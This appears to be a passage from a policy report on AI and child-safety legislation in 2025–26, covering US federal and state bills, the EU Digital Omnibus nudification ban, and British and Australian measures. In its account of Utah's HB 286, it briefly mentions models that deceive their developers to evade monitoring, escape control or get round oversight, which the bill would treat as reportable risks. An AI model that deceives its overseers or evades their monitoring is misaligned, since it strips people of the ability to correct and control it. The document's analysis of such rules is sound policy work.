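*Table 7. The children's bills of summer 2026, from Roll Call, Law360 and Mitchell's *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI* (2026).*

The main duty in the House bill would require a platform to maintain policies against a short list of harms, most of them caused by other people, such as drug dealers and predators. The Senate bill would also make the platform responsible for harm caused by its own design, for example if an endless feed made a girl's eating disorder worse. Companies dislike both, but an industry source told Roll Call in *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) that "reasonable" was a more familiar standard. NetChoice called the House bill a real improvement on the Senate's but still thought it unconstitutional.

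Sponsors of the two versions also disagreed about what the House bill would do to state law. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling" and said the text was meant to let states pass their own duties of care. Cantwell believed it would let social media companies get lawsuits dismissed, including ones like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. A statement of intent does not bind a court, so families suing under state law had reason to want clearer wording in the bill. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal had already called the House's revised bill "dead in the Senate".

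The result complicates the theory that politicians dare not oppose child protection, because hardly any of them had to oppose it. House members could vote for the KIDS Act, or against it as too weak, and senators could approve a stronger bill, without either chamber having to accept the other's. Popularity got children's bills through votes but did not settle which of them should become law. Fifteen children's and medical organisations supported the House bill, while parents and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation opposed it.

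### After the midterm elections

By early December 2026 none of these bills had become law. The Democrats had won both chambers in November and were due to take control in January. The old Congress could still act before then, but Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had little reason to help. Zweifel-Keegan had guessed in June that Schumer would prefer to wait until after the election and negotiate from a stronger position.

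The Democrats' victory has changed what supporters of preemption would have to concede. The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan is rewriting it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the elections could bring a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

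A floor would meet Carson's objection but take away most of what companies wanted from the trade, because a firm would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective". One state might require yearly audits and another might require faster accident reports, and each law could be stronger than a federal rule in one respect and weaker in another. The comparison is harder still for laws about children. Keeping 16-year-olds off companion chatbots protects them more than a warning does, unless one thinks, as the EFF does, that access to information is also worth protecting.

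## 2025 to 2026: catastrophic-risk bills with and without child protection

Trahan and Obernolte aimed the FRONTIER Act at state laws on catastrophic risk, the risk that a very powerful AI model contributes to mass deaths or enormous damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, which cover only catastrophic risk. In 2026, bills in four other states combined similar rules with protections for children, and all four failed. The Trump administration restricted some of the most capable models on national security grounds without legislation.

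### Laws on catastrophic risk alone

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general sue AI companies and required them to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 was much milder. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the Senate passed it 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed SB 243 on companion chatbots.

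SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must post a report on each new frontier model before making it available to others. It must also send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers. The developer decides how to keep its models safe, but it must follow the framework it publishes. Model Republic alleged in early 2026 that Google and OpenAI were already breaking that rule.

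The companies came to accept the law before Newsom signed it. Anthropic endorsed it, Meta called it a "positive step", and OpenAI welcomed a clause that lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own.

The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it in late 2025. Model Republic reports that David Sacks praised her for this. Reports differ on whether the requirement for independent audits survived. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that it did not, while Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that a company must still commission one audit when it first becomes large enough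 for the law to cover it.

Sponsoring such a law can be politically risky. When the RAISE Act's author, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, a campaign fund backed by the AI industry, Leading the Future, targeted him, according to *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that a rival fund backed by Anthropic began a $450,000 advertising campaign for him.

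Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it repeats the California and New York template, but it adds a requirement that large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

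OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, notes that OpenAI had opposed similar bills before. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), an OpenAI executive explains the change by saying that matching laws in three large states amounted to "a de facto nationwide approach". Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. The companies would have preferred a federal law, but three nearly identical state laws gave them much of the uniformity they wanted. Google supported mild chatbot laws for a similar reason.

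### What Utah's bill required

Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported bills combining catastrophic risk and child protection in at least four states: Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, became the best known. The details below come from the version a House committee approved, published as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

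The bill defined a frontier developer as a company that had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Most duties applied to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. The bill exempted university research.

A catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model had to contribute in one of three ways: by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much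 the same form did not count.

Under the bill, a chatbot posed a child safety risk if it might treat a minor in a way that, coming from a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. These rules covered chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use, but only if a large frontier developer operated them, so they would probably have missed Character.AI, the service that Sewell Setzer used. The Nebraska and Tennessee bills dealt with this gap by also covering chatbot providers with revenue of $25 million or more.

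A large developer had to write, publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. If it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use, it also needed a "child protection plan". Table 8 compares the two plans.

| What the plan had to describe | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| How the company applies national, international and industry standards | Yes | Yes |
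| How it assesses and reduces risks, and uses outside evaluators | Yes | Yes |
| How it responds to incidents, updates the plan and makes staff follow it | Yes | Yes |
| The thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous | Yes | No |
| How it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Yes | No |
| How it protects unreleased models from theft | Yes | No |
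| How it manages risks from in-house use, including models that get round oversight | Yes | No |

*Table 8. The two plans in Utah's HB 286.*

The first three rows are the practical argument for a single bill, because the same staff could do much of the work for both plans. The other four concern what a model can do and what happens inside the company, often before the public uses the model. The child protection plan would not have replaced any of these four.

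Other parts of the bill treated the two harms alike. A company had 15 days to report either kind of safety incident to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company had to alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. Critical incidents included the theft of a model, a dangerous loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring outside a test. Every three months, large developers also had to send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their in-house use of models.

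The bill let employees report a danger to the public or to a child through the same channels. It required large developers to offer an anonymous internal process and update the employee monthly on the investigation. Workers who suffered retaliation could sue for damages and twice their lost pay. Model Republic judged these protections broader than SB 53's. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the bill gave injured users and their parents no new right to sue.

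### How the Utah bill ended

A House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January 2026, with two members absent, according to the committee's report to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). When the full House debated the bill, Fiefia described a teenager named Adam who, he said, had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* quotes Fiefia as saying that the company had released the chatbot early to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols". His account matches the allegations in the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI. The story supported the bill's main mechanism, which would have penalised a company for breaking its own published plan, but it did not explain why Utah needed rules on weapons or on models that escape control.

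The House then "circled" the bill, setting it aside without a vote. On 12 February the White House sent the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) contains no legal argument and does not identify which half of the bill was the problem.

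The dated record in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set the bill aside on 5 February, a week before the memo, not a few days after it as Utah Public Radio reports. The memo therefore cannot have caused this first delay, though earlier lobbying might have. Days after the memo, Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* reported that White House officials had urged Fiefia over the previous two weeks to drop the bill, and had offered no changes that would satisfy them.

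The memo angered many Republicans. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called it "preposterous" for the federal government to tell the state to back off. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers from around the country wrote to Trump in early March, protesting the pressure on Utah and other states. Advocates in Utah paid for billboards attacking Sacks.

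Nine parents whose children had died or come to harm after using online platforms also asked Utah's leaders to reconsider. Jennie DeSerio, who sent their letter, told Deseret News that TikTok had shown her son Mason videos about suicide in the days before he killed himself in 2022. HB 286 covered frontier models and chatbots, so it would not have applied to TikTok's recommendations. DeSerio supported it because she believed AI companies were repeating what social media companies had done.

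House Speaker Mike Schultz said that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he told reporters he understood the administration's concerns about states making rules on national security. Cullimore objected that the bill regulated a general technology instead of a particular use. The House sent the bill back to its rules committee on 3 March and killed it by a procedural step, without a final vote, on 6 March, the last day of the session. Fiefia said he would rework it with industry and other interested groups, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

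The child protection half of HB 286 might have failed even without the catastrophic-risk half. Fiefia had a second bill, HB 438, which dealt only with companion chatbots. Leaders of the legislature backed it, and the House passed it by 68 votes to 1, but the Senate rejected it on 5 March by 12 votes to 15, according to the Better Utah Institute. Fifteen senators in a conservative state openly voted against a chatbot bill with special protections for minors, which is evidence against the theory that politicians dare not do so.

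### Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois

Nebraska's bill, LB 1083, had no opponents at its hearing on 9 February. Its sponsor, Tanya Storer, began with the suicides of two teenagers and went on to cyberattacks and weapons. The committee later voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) explains that the new text came from a different bill, which would have barred minors from chatbots with "human-like" features and let users sue. The new text contained nothing on catastrophic risk. The legislature shelved even this version on 17 April. A milder chatbot law, which Google had testified for at the 9 February hearing, passed as part of a bill on agricultural data with 49 votes in favour.

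Tennessee's HB 1898 suggests that the White House could tolerate a combined bill. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the Senate version reflected its comments. StateScoop could not establish which amendments came from Washington (*AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*, 2026). Together, the amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, limited the rules to larger companies and excluded chatbots for customer service and video games. The House passed the bill 94 to 0 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). But the Senate had returned its own version to committee the day before, and it died there. A separate chatbot bill, SB 1700, became law in May.

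In Illinois the combined bill competed with SB 315, which covered catastrophic risk alone. The combined bill, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, would have added a child protection plan and reports of incidents involving children to the frontier rules. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version before switching to SB 315. She told Moore that "recommendations and red lines" had emerged in negotiations, but Moore does not say whose they were. Anthropic had also supported the stricter combined bill. Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House. According to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, both versions of the combined bill failed, as did SB 316, a separate chatbot bill that had passed the Senate.

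| State | Combined bill | How far it got | What passed separately in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 | Committee approved it 8–0; no final vote | Neither subject; the Senate rejected HB 438 on chatbots |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Committee replaced the whole text; legislature shelved it | Chatbot rules |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | House passed it 94–0; Senate version died in committee | Chatbot rules |
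| Illinois | HB 4705 and SB 3261 | Failed after the Senate sponsor switched bills | Catastrophic-risk rules |

*Table 9. The four combined bills of 2026.*

Four bills are too few to show that combining child protection with catastrophic risk caused the failures. The three states that passed laws on catastrophic risk alone had Democratic governors, while three of the four combined bills came from Republican states, where a memo from Trump's White House has more influence. Illinois is the fairest comparison because one legislature considered both kinds of bill in the same session. The rules on catastrophic risk became law there without the children's provisions.

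The combined bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee easily won the votes they received. They stalled when leaders set them aside or a committee rewrote them. Child protection may make a bill politically risky to vote against, but that helps only if leaders allow a vote.

### National security

Schultz's remark about national security reflects a common view in Trump's party that frontier models are a matter for the federal government. In May 2026, as the Illinois Senate was passing SB 315, Trump was considering another executive order on AI (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The order, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require a licence.

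On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

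The three state laws make companies publish plans and report incidents, whereas the federal government took models off the market for almost three weeks. It did so without a vote in Congress or any appeal to child safety. National security is also a popular cause, with its own long record of overcoming objections to regulation.

This approach gives companies and the public much less information. A developer can read SB 53 to learn what it must do, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The next president could abandon the framework without asking Congress. Export controls are meant for technology that might reach a hostile state, not for a model that evades its developer's controls inside an American company, a danger Utah's bill covered through the quarterly reports on in-house use.

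### The case for an alliance

At the Nebraska hearing, Storer made the main argument for a combined bill, that child safety and public safety "are not separate problems" because the models that might help someone build a weapon also run the chatbots that children use. The rough transcript, the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), shows that this argument could appeal to a wide range of groups. Doris told the senators that his group, which drafts bills on severe AI risks, worked with child safety groups and religious organisations. The witnesses for the bill included a paediatrician, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the parents' group Mothers Against Media Addiction.

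Michele Neily, a former FBI agent who leads the parents' group in Nebraska, told the committee that without accountability from the start, the authorities "spend years playing catch-up" while people suffer. She had investigated drug dealing arranged on social media and found the companies slow to provide evidence. By her reasoning, a legislature should set up incident reporting and whistleblower protection early, whichever of the two harms comes first.

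Some organisations work on both child protection and catastrophic risk. The Transparency Coalition testified for the chatbot bill whose text replaced LB 1083 and, according to Illinois Senate Democrats, supported SB 315 in Illinois. The Alliance for Secure AI backs EPIC's bill to make chatbot companies liable for injuries to users. Liability may be the most useful tool the two causes share. Families are suing over chatbots that allegedly encouraged violence as well as suicide. If courts decide what care a company owes a depressed teenager, later plaintiffs could rely on those rulings after a much larger disaster. The combined bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee did not take this approach and relied mainly on the attorney general for enforcement.

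Leicht favours a closer connection than putting two plans in one bill. He suggests that advocates oppose age checks in child safety laws and support tests for deception and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Such tests would protect lonely teenagers and also show whether developers can detect these tendencies in more powerful systems. The same tests would then serve both child protection and catastrophic-risk policy, so a committee could not delete one and keep the other.

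Early in 2026 he also warned against answering popular demands by adding "very clever frontier policy on top". He expected negotiators to throw it out when it conflicted with something more urgent, which is almost exactly what the Nebraska committee did in March.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that rules for children mostly concern how a product behaves towards its users, while many of the worst dangers involve models no child will ever use, such as one a company runs only in its own laboratory or one a foreign government steals. A bill covering both subjects needs separate provisions for these dangers, and those provisions are the easiest to lose in a negotiation because no grieving parents are pressing for them.

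Cullimore and Margaret Busse, the director of Utah's commerce department, argued that a state should regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it. Someone who holds that view can consistently vote for a chatbot law and against most rules for frontier developers. Fiefia replied that his bill did not touch development, because it only required companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents. The bill prescribed no technical method, but it did require companies to describe how they set capability thresholds and guarded unreleased models, which are both part of development.

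A second difficulty is that legislators who want to protect children do not need the catastrophic-risk half of the bill. In Nebraska and Tennessee they passed chatbot rules separately, and industry gave them good reason to. Tech Nebraska, a business association, told the committee that it supported the chatbot bill partly because the bill protected model developers from automatic liability for other companies' use of their models. An advocate of catastrophic-risk rules would probably oppose that protection. Once the milder bill was available, a senator could vote for child safety without supporting any duty on frontier developers.

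Including child protection in a bill can also add opponents. The EFF and other digital rights groups object to many children's laws because they lead to age checks, which reporting on biological weapons does not. HB 286 did not require age checks, but a company would have needed some idea of which users were minors to report incidents involving them. Conservatives who think parents should supervise children's use of technology also had a reason to resist. Chris Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a Utah group that favours lighter regulation, asked whether such policies "empower or replace parental decision making".

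Supporters also risk their credibility when they describe a combined bill by its more popular half. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, titled a press release by MacKenzie about HB 286 *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. The release mentioned cybersecurity but not weapons or loss of control. This made it easy for Schultz to reply, accurately, that the bill went beyond protecting children.

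By the summer, supporters of catastrophic-risk rules had less need to borrow examples from child safety. At the signing of SB 315, Didech cited a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its use as a hacking tool. The bill had no provision on chatbots and minors, and every Illinois House member who voted supported it.

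### What the polls can show

Supporters of combined bills often cite polls, but most of the questions combine the two causes, so the answers don't show how much support each has. Storer told her committee that 85 per cent of 500 registered Nebraska voters would support requiring AI developers to adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and child safety". A voter who cared about only one of these could have answered yes. In Utah, the Secure AI Project, which wanted the state's bill to pass, commissioned a poll in which 71 per cent worried that the state would not regulate AI enough, "potentially harming children and consumers". That wording gave respondents a reason to worry.

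Another Utah poll, by Public Opinion Strategies in January 2026, comes closer to a useful test because it asked about the components of HB 286. Deseret News reports that more than 90 per cent of voters supported each one, and about 80 per cent did so strongly. If the rules on catastrophic risk were as popular as the rules on children, they did not need the children's rules to win over the public, but a poll can hardly detect a difference when nearly everybody supports everything. It is also easy to agree that companies should publish safety plans when nobody has mentioned a drawback.

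The Institute for Family Studies found that 90 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to put chatbot harms to minors ahead of blocking state AI laws. The result does not show how they would rank child protection against catastrophic risk.

A survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, suggests that appealing to child safety could weaken the case for regulation. It found that 87 per cent of Utah voters wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. But 80 per cent said that monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, while 8 per cent named technology companies and 3 per cent the state government. Opponents of a child-safety bill can therefore argue that the responsibility lies with parents. They can't make that argument against a bill about cyberattacks, which parents can't prevent.

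To measure how much mentioning children adds to support for a bill, a pollster would have to divide voters at random into three groups and describe the same bill to one as protection from catastrophe, to another as protection for children, and to the third as both. The German survey on scanning private devices used a related method. In an American version, the pollster should also read each group the best argument against the bill and ask whether a legislator's vote on it would change how they vote. Almost any safety measure wins approval in these polls, so answers given after the opposing argument would be more informative.

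## 2025 to 2026: the European Union, Britain, Australia and Brazil

The American record depends heavily on two features of the country's legal system. The First Amendment lets judges strike down rules on speech, and states can regulate AI even against the president's wishes. If governments without those features also hold back general AI rules while adding protections for children, neither feature can be the main cause. The European Union is the closest parallel, because a single law in 2026 postponed many of its AI rules and banned AI systems that make CSAM.

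### How the ban entered the EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and border control. Those duties were scheduled to start on 2 August 2026.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The new dates would depend on when technical standards were ready (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The final deadlines would be 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The proposal did not include a ban on nudification.

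In late December, xAI gave Grok a picture-editing feature on the social network X, and users began using it to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 depicting child sexual abuse (Eunews, 2026). The Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, the Commission described the behaviour as already illegal.

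Existing law still had gaps. Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that the Digital Services Act could cover Grok because it was part of X, but could not cover a separate nudification app. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes but set no firm limit on making sexual ones. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a "lacuna" in the law and used the omnibus to fill it.

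The lead negotiators had left a ban out of their first draft. In *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU*, the Greens/EFA group says its own amendment added one, after it "had to push hard against Conservatives". The group has an interest in claiming credit. During the talks, Digital Watch reported only that the missing ban had prompted other groups to consider amendments. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 13 March 2026, adding separate bans on non-consensual intimate images and AI-made CSAM. Five days later, Parliament's committees approved a text by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Niestadt's summary of the committees' version mentions only images made without consent, so the separate clause on children appears to have come from the governments.

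The timing is good evidence that the Grok scandal caused the ban. Neither the November proposal nor the first parliamentary draft contained it, and both institutions had adopted it within three months of the scandal. But the EU had already decided to criminalise publishing such images throughout the Union, under a directive on violence against women that applies from 2027. The scandal made an existing concern urgent while a suitable law was open for amendment.

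The full Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the final law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. These votes don't measure support for the ban alone, because members had to vote on it together with the postponements.

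Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who was the other lead negotiator, told entrepreneurs during the final debate that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, she ends her remarks with the ban on systems that generate CSAM. She does not mention the ban on nudifying adults, which McNamara called an achievement for the people affected, "overwhelmingly women". While defending deregulation, she chose the part of the ban that concerned children, much as Sacks did in Washington.

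### What the ban covers

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its two clauses. The first covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers CSAM, regardless of consent. Both apply to companies that put an AI system on the market and to people who use one.

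A company breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if three conditions hold together:

- the system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user could get that result without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

An app sold for undressing people in photographs is therefore illegal because of its purpose. A general image generator is illegal if an ordinary request can repeatedly produce a nude picture of a real person and the company has not installed adequate filters. It stays legal if users can get such a picture only by substantially altering the model. Users break the law only if they deliberately use a system to make the banned material.

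*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislature's reasons, which courts may use to interpret the law. Acceptable safeguards include removing sexual images from training data, teaching a model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This test is more forgiving than the "not foreseeably capable" standard in the Californian chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, but it still leaves room for dispute. Seck and Maier had asked legislators to make companies explain in detail how their safeguards work so that outsiders could check them.

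The ban excludes pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and it defines those parts narrowly. Seck and Maier note that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, so the ban may not cover much of what caused the scandal. But the narrow definition and the exception for consent together avoid two of the objections that the American Justice Department raised against Minnesota's nudification law.

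National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its annual turnover (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Those penalties will worry xAI more than the small, anonymous operators who run much of this market. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages showing their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool.

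The audit dates from October 2026, before the ban applied, so it describes the problem the ban has to solve. Most of the harm was on small sites, often hosted abroad. Shultz and colleagues note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing an image, whereas the Take It Down Act and new British rules allow 48 hours. They want the ban to cover sites that link to nudification tools, and they want duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

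### What the EU postponed or left unfinished for children

The same omnibus delayed some protections for children. Education is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, and the duties on AI systems used there will not apply until December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* also describes a new mechanism that can limit the Act's requirements for AI toys where toy safety law already has similar ones. The amended text allows this only if the overall level of protection does not fall, though the Greens had feared a complete exemption. The legislature acted fastest on sexual images and accepted delay on software that may grade or select children at school.

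The omnibus, though deregulatory, did not delay the AI Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that develop models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the dangers they identify. These duties are the nearest European equivalent to California's SB 53, and child protection played no part in their survival.

A much older child protection proposal has fared worse than the nudification ban. On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation that would oblige online services, including messaging services, to detect, report and remove CSAM and to detect adults who groom children (Council of the EU, 2025). On 11 May 2026 the EU institutions were still negotiating it. Tar (2026), in *Scope, provider coverage, removal orders draw broad provisional agreement*, reported progress on which services the law would cover and on orders to remove material, but no political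 agreement on orders to block websites.

The nudification ban and the proposal to scan private messages were both meant to stop the sexual abuse of children. The ban took about seven months from its proposal to Parliament's final vote. Scanning met more resistance because it would affect everyone who sends private messages, while the ban burdens companies that few people want to defend. American age-verification laws for social media met similar resistance because they also burdened adults.

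### Britain

Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but it has yet to pass them. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

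Two weeks earlier, on 29 April, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had become law. It makes it a crime to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool for generating CSAM. A government factsheet published while the act was still a bill gave the maximum sentence as five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence applies throughout the United Kingdom, with defences for the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. Ministers can also permit organisations to possess such tools to test what models can do, so that testers don't risk prosecution for finding a flaw. The official text of the act marks the offence as "prospective", meaning the government must make a further order to bring it into force.

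The act also protects adults, by creating an offence covering tools made to generate intimate images and requiring services to take down such images within 48 hours. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, reports that individuals can be criminally liable if they fail to comply. The government introduced the bill in February 2025, ten months before the Grok scandal, so the British offence on CSAM tools did not depend on the scandal, though the scandal does explain the timing of the European ban.

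The law on chatbots is less settled. The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on search engines and on services where users share content, and lawyers doubted whether it covered private conversations with a chatbot. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that Ofcom thought AI-generated content was probably covered already, but questions remained about whether the framework was strong enough. The 2026 act does not contain a full set of chatbot duties. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to extend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an existing act and Parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend. A second act of April 2026, on children's wellbeing and schools, also made it possible for ministers to restrict children's access to social media.

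British ministers therefore obtained broad powers over children's technology before Parliament had seen a general AI bill. By the autumn the government still could not agree how far general AI rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing its own AI law.

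A new clause that the government proposed in October for a cyber security bill weakens the contrast. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament accepts it, Britain will gain powers over the most capable models without a dedicated AI law or an appeal to child safety. The American government took a similar route when it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

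### Australia

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, dropped them as a separate set of obligations and relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps. Eight days later, on 10 December, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect.

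Parliament had passed the ban in November 2024, by 102 votes to 13 in the lower house and 34 to 19 in the Senate. It requires platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. Most of the American laws that lasted put parents in charge, but Australia was able to pass a strict children's law without doing so.

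The ban applies to services where users interact with one another, so it does not cover AI companions. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered industry-drafted codes of practice that require chatbot services to keep sexual content and material encouraging self-harm from minors. The codes are enforceable by fines, and those on companions applied from March 2026. Australia thus adopted binding duties for chatbots used by children three months before it decided against binding duties for AI in general.

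The first official figures on the ban came in January 2026, when the government and the regulator announced that platforms had deactivated, removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they had identified as belonging to under-16s. The figure shows that companies acted and could identify many young users once the law required it, but not how many children left social media. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include second accounts, abandoned accounts or mistakes. It also leaves out the accounts of children whom the platforms failed to detect and new accounts that children opened with a false age.

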